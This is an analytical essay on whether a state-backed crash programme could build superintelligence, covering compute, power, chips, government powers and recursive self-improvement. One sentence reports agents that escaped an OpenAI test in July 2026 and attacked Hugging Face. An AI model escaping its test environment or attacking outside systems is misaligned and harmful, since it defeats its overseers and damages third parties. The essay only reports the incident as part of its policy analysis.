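The Human Brain Project began in 2013 with a clear goal and no known way to reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Government Capacity* uses it to argue that a successful moonshot needs both a "what" and a "how". Many neuroscientists thought from the outset that the necessary technology didn't exist, and in 2014 hundreds signed a letter of protest. The organisers later shifted the project towards building shared tools for brain research. The project had spent about €600 million when it ended, according to *Nature*. The €1 billion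 that the Federation gives as its cost was the planned budget.

### Why some succeeded

The clearest difference is that the two successful programmes had a theory that predicted what would work. Frisch and Peierls could calculate roughly what a lump of uranium would do before anyone had made one. Nobody could calculate how many deductions per second a machine would need to understand a sentence. The brain simulators had a similar problem, since nobody knows how much detail a simulation needs.

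Both successes also had a goal that anyone could check, since the bomb had to explode and the astronauts had to come home from the Moon. A project without a proper test can spend years improving the wrong thing. The Fifth Generation researchers made good progress on deductions per second, which they could measure, but that was a poor guide to whether a computer could reason about the world.

Pursuing several routes at once rescued the Manhattan Project from a failed design, but it helps only if at least one route leads to the goal. Strategic Computing paid for several competing kinds of parallel computer, all meant to serve much the same idea of what intelligence is. Apollo compared its routes on paper and built only one.

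Priority over resources matters too, as the German case shows. The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars and Apollo $98 billion, many times as much as any of the three failures. But the Congressional Research Service compares both with American research into energy technology, which cost $118 billion between 1974 and 2008, nearly as much as the two combined, and is generally regarded as less successful. That research was spread over 35 years and had to serve several goals at once, such as cheaper energy, a cleaner environment and less reliance on any one fuel. So money without a single target doesn't seem to be enough, although nobody has tried a Manhattan-sized budget on an AI theory as weak as those of the 1980s.

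Five cases can't prove much about causes, and the sample is biased because people remember and imitate successes. Wellerstein notes calls for a new Manhattan Project for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and even nutritional supplements. He finds that such phrases were rare during the Cold War and became more common only after the Soviet Union fell. Nobody calls for a new version of the Fifth Generation project, which failed. Wellerstein suggests that people invoke America's "War on Cancer" less often because cancer still kills so many that the effort looks like a failure, even though many cancers are now treatable. Hindsight also distorts our view of the conditions that led to success or failure. If the Human Brain Project had worked, its critics would probably get little mention now, and only as scientists who lacked vision.

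Even so, the first condition doesn't depend entirely on hindsight. Physicists had a quantitative argument for the bomb in 1940, and neuroscientists said in 2014 that they had nothing comparable for the brain.

### How superintelligence compares

AI companies do have something that resembles a theory. Researchers have found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to this pattern in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

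loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 represents the part of text that no model can predict. The other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little data.

The invented model from the first section had 100 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.86. Making both numbers ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute and lowers the loss to about 1.77. The geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next token therefore rises from about 16 per cent to 17 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula mostly to much smaller models, and other researchers have disputed the exact constants, so these results are only a rough guide.

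A builder can therefore forecast fairly well what loss a bigger compute budget will produce. But nobody can work out from a loss of 1.77 whether the model could run a chemistry laboratory. A small average improvement might come from slightly better guesses at everyday prose or from getting the hard step in a proof right. The formula also leaves out the later, reward-based stages of training. It doesn't let a builder predict a model's abilities from compute in the way Frisch and Peierls could predict the size of the explosion from kilograms of uranium.

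Someone who invests in scaling is still in a better position than DARPA was. DARPA's rule counts were guesses about a method nobody had used to drive a car, while investors in scaling are extrapolating from more than a decade in which larger neural networks have kept gaining new abilities. That trend may still flatten out below superintelligence, and no theory predicts whether it will.

There is no agreed test of success either. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in practically every field, and people would disagree about which fields count and who should judge. The word "superintelligence" has also become less useful as a target, because it is now used for AI that already exists. By October 2026, the Department of Energy was using "Super Intelligence (SI)" in announcements to describe the AI that its scientists already work with, and the White House website *America's Super Intelligence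 Initiatives* offered "SI literacy" to schoolchildren.

But a builder who mainly wants power may not need an agreed test, or even superintelligence. It could choose a narrower goal that its managers can easily check, such as an AI that does the project's research better and more cheaply than its staff.

Several companies are now trying to build very capable AI in parallel, but they mostly train large neural networks on similar chips and data, so they could all get stuck at the same point. A merger of the kind Aschenbrenner expects might make this worse, since a single leadership has less reason to keep funding an approach it doesn't believe in. But a single project wouldn't have to duplicate experiments that rivals run in secret, and it could use the chips this saved to try stranger ideas in small experiments, which cost much less than a second plutonium plant.

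Priority is the easiest condition to meet. A large state could give a project first claim on chips, electricity and staff, and the biggest technology companies already spend far more on data centres each year than the whole Manhattan Project cost, even after adjusting for inflation.

Superintelligence therefore meets one condition well and the others only in part, which puts premise 2 somewhere between the atomic bomb and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Even if superintelligence is closer to the bomb, its cost could be badly underestimated. The best early estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost was too low by a factor of five, although the physics was sound.

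### The argument over the Manhattan analogy

A commission that advises Congress proposed an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and a few months later, in February 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks such comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting policy.

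One of her objections is about who leads the work. American presidents can order a nuclear strike alone, but voters choose them and Congress can remove them. The heads of AI companies, whose decisions could eventually harm millions of people, answer to investors. An article in the newspaper Mint adds that the government started the atomic project, ran it and understood the science, none of which is true of AI.

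Gibbons also thinks AI would be much harder to keep under control than nuclear weapons. Nuclear states guard their weapons closely, while AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. She cites the agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face.

AI also differs in purpose, since companies sell it to almost anyone for almost any use, while the government was the only customer for the bomb. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who note that neither project had to win over a wide range of individuals and firms. Gibbons quotes two experts who say the nuclear world has nothing like the public release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

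These are good reasons not to copy nuclear policy, but they are weaker objections to premise 2, because whether a concentrated effort can build something doesn't depend much on whether a general or a chief executive runs it. Gibbons also accepts that the analogy is useful in one respect, since it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to individuals.

People who use the analogy can also reply that they are recommending a change in how AI is developed, so differences between today's AI development and the wartime project don't refute them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) presents the current arrangement as the problem. It argues that the stakes for national security are too high to leave frontier AI research open to spying and sabotage, and claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Companies release models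 widely for business reasons, and a government that paid for a model could keep it secret. Private companies needn't be an obstacle, because industrial contractors did much of the work on the bomb. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes support for a version built on long government-backed contracts with leading AI companies. AI has many uses, but so does fission, and the wartime project concentrated on one of them.

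I think this reply works against the objections about leadership and purpose. It is weaker against the objection about spread, because the original project's secrecy didn't work very well. Soviet spies penetrated it deeply, while Congress was told little about it. The reply also doesn't supply the missing theory. The Army could take over a bomb project that rested on a calculation, but it wouldn't learn how to build superintelligence by taking over an AI company.

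The Manhattan Project's purpose also changed, which matters to anyone using it as a model. According to Wellerstein, the bomb began as a deterrent against a German one. Germany turned out to have no serious programme, but work continued, and the target became Japan. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy on the bomb.

### The Genesis Mission

The American programme that officials most often compare with the Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department's chief of staff called it "on par with" the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to MeriTalk's *DOE to Unveil First Genesis Mission Awards July 22* (2026). The mission aims to double the output of American research and development by giving scientists better AI, data and computers.

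In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 federal agencies for the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The mission's challenges include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, new materials, quantum computers and parts for nuclear weapons. On the same day the Energy Department chose its first 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4. The largest would spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build and run nuclear power plants more cheaply, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Selection only opened negotiations, and the department could still withdraw. Later selections brought the first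 year's total to 297 projects.

The research teams use AI to answer questions in their own fields, and the programme's platform gives them access to models and software from industry partners. This is not a project to build superintelligence. The programme's director, Darío Gil, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that coverage dwells too much on the AI, when the point is "AI for something". The programme could fully succeed, delivering better drugs and cheaper reactors, without producing a model more capable than the ones it started with.

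Genesis also spreads its money thinly across many goals and hundreds of teams, so it has more in common with the energy research of the 1970s than with Los Alamos. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in a single year, which would be more than $120 billion today.

It could still help somebody else build superintelligence. Gil has spoken of building AI supercomputers and preparing data to train the next generation of AI, and one of the White House's challenges is to design far more efficient chips for AI computing. A government that later chose to pursue superintelligence through a crash programme would already have some of the machines, the data and contracts with the leading companies, but it would still have to fund the programme.

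## The money, chips and power a project would need

A government that wanted to go beyond Genesis and build superintelligence would first need to know how much compute it could get. The most detailed public estimate is in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Berg and Ho (2025). They imagine a United States government project that pools the private sector's AI chips and spends as large a share of GDP as the government once spent on NASA. They assume political support and look mainly at physical limits. They conclude that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

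### What $244 billion a year buys

At the peak of Apollo, NASA received about 0.8 per cent of American GDP, which would have been $244 billion in 2025. Berg and Ho suppose that the project spends this much every year for three years, and work out the compute as follows:

- Hardware takes 80 per cent of the money.
- In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. That is the value for money of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, at a price of roughly $45,000.
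- Chips improve by 30 per cent per dollar each year, so three years of spending buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years would at the first year's prices. The project ends up with about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second.
- The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.
- The chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.
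- Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the speed.

The total is

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

This is more than 10²⁸, Cotra's median for her hypothesis based on a human lifetime, but far less than the 10³² to 10³⁷ she gave for brain-sized networks. Even a project on this scale would depend on her low estimates being right or on methods having improved a lot since 2020.

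Berg and Ho also make a second estimate, based on the chips that American companies are likely to buy anyway. They extrapolate Nvidia's sales, take the American share and arrive at about $230 billion of hardware a year. By the end of 2027 that adds up to 27 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its speed relative to an H100. They say that running all of these chips for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which looks too high. On the assumptions of the first calculation, 27 million H100-equivalents would give about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would take a utilisation of about 64 per cent. The discrepancy matters little, since 1.9 × 10²⁹ is very close to their headline figure.

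The agreement between the two routes weakens the case for government funding. If American companies were going to spend about that much anyway, most of the gain comes from putting everyone's chips under one management. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and move progress forward by about a year, compared with two years for the full project.

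### The power figure

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than the 5.7 GW that New York City uses on average. They start with a server with eight H100s that draws 10,200 watts, add a tenth for cooling and other overheads, and assume that chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. Finally, they multiply the total by the 40 per cent utilisation rate.

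That last step seems to be a mistake. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into training, and a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power. The site also needs enough capacity for when all the chips are busy at once. Without the factor of 0.4, the requirement is 7.4 / 0.4 = 18.5 GW.

A real data centre supports the higher number. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 must have about 1.16 million. Colossus 2 has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts (MW). At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 GW, though chips made in 2027 should use less power for the same amount of computing.

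The correction weakens Berg and Ho's conclusion that it would be a while before power held the project back. They based it on American utilities' plans to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. That would cover the original 7.4 GW but less than half of the corrected 18.5 GW. The hard part is bringing so much power to one place by 2027. The United States already has around 1,200 GW of generating capacity, and at Berg and Ho's prices 18.5 GW of gas capacity would cost only about $20 billion.

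The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 was built by Amazon for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2. The five largest sites under construction would together reach about 9.1 GW by 2028. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and if that continues, the first site big enough for the whole project would open around the start of 2030.

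A project in more of a hurry would have to train one model across several sites. In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI judged this feasible and estimated that a company could draw on 2 to 45 GW across sites by 2030. The sites would need very fast links to exchange updates to the model's parameters, but Epoch AI expected those links to be easier to get than the power.

### How much a state could add

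Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report published after their first-quarter results. That is almost as much in one year as the $732 billion Berg and Ho's imagined project would spend in three. The companies' total includes warehouses and foreign data centres. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counts only AI-related investment in the United States and still gets about 0.8 per cent of GDP, the share NASA received at the peak of Apollo.

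However, no single company has that much to spend on training, because the $725 billion is split among four rivals and they need many of their chips to serve customers.

An extra $244 billion a year from the government would raise the four companies' spending by about a third. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it grows by a third in about three months. The fourfold or fivefold increase from consolidation would take 14 to 16 months at the same rate, so the power to merge projects matters much more than the money.

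Shortages would also limit what extra money could buy. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* reports that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, fewer than the project's 27 million. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to feed the processor quickly. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes this memory as an increasingly binding constraint, and two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. A sudden, enormous government order would partly just drive up the price.

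Government money would matter more in a slump, because a state could keep building after investors became unwilling to fund more. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at the biggest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at the same pace.

### What more compute has bought

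A formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives a first estimate of how much 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would improve a model. Their work suggests training on about 20 tokens for each parameter, so the project's model would have about 40 trillion parameters and train on about 800 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.73 for this model, compared with 1.83 for a model trained with GPT-4's compute. The lowest loss the formula allows is 1.69, so using 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 would remove about three quarters of the remaining loss that training can remove.

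The project might struggle to find 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words, many of them in low-quality text. Epoch expected between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens to be available by 2030, allowing for images, video and repeated use of the same text. The project's requirement is near the bottom of that range. It could also have existing models write training material, which works well in subjects like mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

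The research organisation METR tests models' abilities directly. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Someone would still need to check the model's work on tasks of that length. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 managed tasks that take a person 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, managed 214 minutes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. METR says its current tasks can't give reliable readings above 16 hours, and in March 2026 it corrected a modelling choice that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth.

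Mathematics tests have also become too easy to measure further progress. In July 2025 the best models failed to solve about 95 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43, but those changes can't explain a jump of that size.

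More compute is only one cause of these gains. Developers also improved their algorithms, added training that rewards finished tasks and let models work longer on each answer. The software around a model can also make a big difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. On the same day, with the same parameters, it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working notes. A project that relied on compute alone might improve much less than the recent trend suggests, and a rival with better methods might get the same results with less compute.

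Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the money is going into the wrong kind of model. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world works and can't plan well, because it can't predict the effects of its actions. He would rather train systems on video and other sensory data.

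The results in mathematics and software are good evidence that language models can do some reasoning, but weak evidence that they can handle physical work such as cooking or construction. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have to handle that work too. A project that only wanted an AI to do computer research could succeed even if LeCun is right about the physical world. His preferred systems would also need a lot of chips, so a project could switch to them without wasting its hardware. But its managers would first have to recognise that their approach was wrong, and a larger budget wouldn't make them better at recognising it.

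### Delays that money can't remove

Berg and Ho acknowledge that their schedule may be too fast. Builders planning a run a thousand times larger than their last one usually do smaller experiments first to learn which settings still work at the new size, then trial runs to find faults before they become expensive. Berg and Ho suspect that such problems helped make training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 slower and more laborious than expected. If a project increased its compute in three tenfold steps, and each step took 100 days of training and 100 days of experiments and repairs, the three steps would take 600 days however many chips the project owned.

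The project would also need chips for experiments, which would leave fewer for the main training run. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expects a leading company to use only about a fifth of its compute for training runs by the end of 2027. A larger share would go to research experiments, and much of the rest to generating training data and serving customers. If the project divided its compute the same way, its 100-day run would use about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

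Training can only go so fast, because each correction to the parameters has to wait for the one before. Builders can base each correction on more text, but beyond a certain amount the extra text hardly improves it. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would cap a training run at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP with 2024 chips and networks. The project would stay below that limit, but one aimed at Cotra's brain-sized estimates would exceed it.

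Computing clusters can be built faster than people expect. Berg and Ho point out that Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally have been impressive. Power stations take longer to build, about five years for the most recent American ones above 3 GW, though a government could divert electricity from existing plants while it built new ones.

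### Who has the chips

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | about 1.2 million |
| A leading AI company, end of 2027 (Dean's forecast) | 15–20 million |
| Sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | 20.2 million |
| Berg and Ho's project, end of 2027 | 27 million |
| Worldwide total, end of 2027 (Dean's forecast) | 100 million |

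Dean made his forecasts in April 2025, and they have held up reasonably well so far. He expected a world total of 18 million by the end of that year, slightly fewer than Epoch later counted. If he is right about 2027, one company will have more than half of the compute that Berg and Ho assign to a national project. Two or three companies could match the national project by merging their efforts.

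Only the United States could assemble the full amount soon, and it would still depend on its allies. Dean estimates that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90 per cent of its market and that South Korea's SK Hynix has about 60 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory. A coalition of the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would therefore control most of what a project needs. A war over Taiwan might convince Washington to start a crash programme, but could also cut off its supply of chips.

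China has the money and can build power stations quickly, but it is short of chips. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 27 million H100-equivalents would cost $2.1 trillion, and Huawei couldn't make that many. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. The gap should shrink to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia's chips should then get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

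American export policy could change this. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Those chips would still provide only a ninth of what Berg and Ho's project needs. China could also concentrate the compute it has. Dean expects the country to hold about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027 and to direct it towards a single national project. That project would have about 12 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as a leading American company would have, though the estimates of Huawei's output make this look optimistic.

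### How a government could assemble a project

The easiest method for a government is to sign contracts with companies. It could offer them money, electricity and building permits in return for pooling their chips and researchers. This would depend on rivals agreeing to work together and give up some of their commercial business.

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of their other customers, according to Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Berg and Ho expect a project to use it to get power equipment ahead of other buyers. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points to another clause, which lets the president control how scarce materials and facilities are distributed. If he used it to send nearly all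 large supplies of AI chips to one project, nobody else could train a leading model, even though shareholders would still own every company. She notes that lawyers dispute whether he could do this in practice, especially without Congress or the courts.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic days to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if it refused. In an analysis excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes between demanding the existing model without those limits and forcing the company to retrain it without safety restrictions. He considers the second more extreme, and says Congress wrote the law with steel mills and tank factories in mind.

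When Anthropic refused, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk instead of taking control of its model, according to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government won in court that September. The government had punished Anthropic by refusing to buy from it, which is nearly the opposite of drafting it into a national project. The dispute also showed that although an order can move chips from one building to another, no statute stops researchers who object, and whose ideas the project would need, from resigning.

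Government ownership of AI companies has gained supporters on both the left and the right. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government take half of each large AI company. Trump, whose administration had already bought a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, showed interest in some kind of public stake. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* reports that OpenAI has suggested 5 per cent, provided that its competitors give up the same. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) wants the state to take the companies without compensation.

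Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks that democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies but that gradual nationalisation has already begun through shares, subsidies and government contracts. He may be right about the trend, but most of these measures would not create a concentrated project. If a government owned 5 per cent of each of five companies, it would receive dividends, but the companies would still run competing projects. Even the half share of each company that Sanders proposes would create a concentrated project only if the government used its votes to merge them.

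There are also good reasons to expect no such project. Governments mostly buy the steel, electricity and jet engines their armies depend on from private industry, and keep only the finished weapons secret. They could treat AI the same way if a model needs a lot of specialised work before it is useful to an army. If the model can do that work itself, its parameters are what need protecting, and the case for taking over the data centre is stronger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that it might be better if AGI were a government project, but he told an audience in early 2026 that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

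Others oppose a government project. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that competition is better than officials at choosing which companies and technical ideas to support. This argument is about what governments should do, and governments have ignored such advice before. But it also bears on premise 2, because a project that chooses its methods badly may waste the compute it gained by merging.

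The American government doesn't appear to be planning a crash programme to build superintelligence in late 2026. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a new "Super Intelligence Force" that will consult companies, consumers and religious groups. The force has 120 days to write a report on risks and regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and none of its reported duties involves training a model.

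### A small or secret project

A small group can't buy 27 million chips, but it can do more than the size of the leading projects suggests. Epoch's ranking includes data centres planned for roughly 100 MW or more. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a site just below that size could hold about 120,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days, with the utilisation that Berg and Ho assume, it could train a model with

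1.2 × 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A training run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be larger than the largest with a published estimate, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips would cost around $5 billion at Berg and Ho's price, which a rich individual or a medium-sized state could afford. But the run would use only about 1/240 of the compute that the national project could use.

Better methods reduce that gap over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. A 240-fold reduction takes nearly eight halvings. If the trend continued and the methods became public, a small group could repeat the national project's run about five years later, or three to nine years later across the plausible range.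 It would then have only enough chips to run about one 220th as many copies as the national project. Falling compute requirements therefore help small groups to follow, but someone else would probably build superintelligence first. A small project's best hope of winning is to find an idea that its larger rivals have missed, and such an idea may exist if LeCun is right about language models.

Keeping the project secret would be another problem. Epoch AI finds data centres through planning permits, company announcements and satellite images, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment it can see. An 18.5 GW site would be impossible to hide. Smaller sites are easier to miss, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. The few manufacturers that make the chips would also notice an order for hundreds of thousands of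 new ones.

It is much easier to hide what a known data centre is doing. A satellite can't tell whether chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that even the American government can't know how China uses its chips without better information about who is renting them. A state or large company could spread a secret run across known sites. It would have to explain why customers were getting less compute, and keep hundreds of researchers quiet. Their silence could be a clue, as it was in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission.

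## Whether AI could do the remaining research

Nobody knows what methods would turn 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP into a superintelligence, so a project with enough chips would still have to discover them. If the project could build an AI that does AI research better than its staff, that AI might find the methods. If that worked, premise 2 wouldn't require anyone to have a theory of superintelligence at the start.

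### Round the loop

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips, and has just trained a model that can write and test code. The plan then runs in a loop:

1. The laboratory runs thousands of copies of the model, which propose changes to the training method, write the code and carry out experiments.
2. With this extra labour, the laboratory finds improvements sooner. One of them might reach the same performance with 10 per cent less compute.
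3. The laboratory uses the improved methods to train a new model on the same chips. The new model is more capable, cheaper to run, or both.
4. Copies of the new model take over the research.

Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and a weak form of it already exists. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that looks for better algorithms. It found some that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent.

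Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow, even if AI does all the research. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to find them, progress slows down.

### How fast the doublings come

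Models of the loop often start from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A measures how good the AI is. Many economists use algorithmic efficiency, which is the performance a laboratory gets from each unit of compute. dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, k is a constant that sets the timescale, and r is the returns parameter, which measures how much past progress speeds up further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of growth, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few go like this:

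| Doubling | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 48 |
| All five | 34 | 135 |

Five doublings, which make the AI 32 times better, take less than three years if r is 1.5 and more than eleven if r is 0.5. At 1.5, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so a graph of A climbs towards a vertical line, called an asymptote. At 0.5, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

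Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how r depends on two quantities that economists can try to measure. One is λ, which measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because twice as many people working at once duplicate some of each other's work. The other is β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of researchers, and

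r = 1 + λ − β.

Doublings therefore speed up only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. Other writers use the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Doublings speed up only if this ratio is above 1.

Thorstad objects to the intelligence explosion partly because he thinks β is large. There is good evidence that it is above zero. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping chip density doubling on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. AI research has also used up some easy gains that can only be made once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, which Hoffmann and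 colleagues did in 2022.

But chips and crops don't do research. A denser chip may help its designers a little, while a more efficient AI researcher can be run in more copies. The history of other industries therefore shows that ideas get harder to find without showing that λ is smaller than β for AI. Tadepalli collects several estimates of λ/β for software:

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
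| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the ranges include 1. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion, but it rests on only a few years of data.

Some apparent evidence of diminishing returns comes from the choice of measure. El Louadi notes that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top. Ord gives an example from chess. A program's rating may rise in a straight line while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, and both are fair descriptions of the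 same progress.

### Why the time round the loop matters

The equation treats progress as continuous, but a laboratory has to finish one improvement before that improvement can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it changes the mathematics.

If r = 2 and A starts at 1, k can be set so that the continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. With the same k, but with the laboratory applying its gains only once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, because the multiplier itself keeps rising. But A remains finite after any finite number of years, because the laboratory can complete only a finite number of rounds of improvement in that time.

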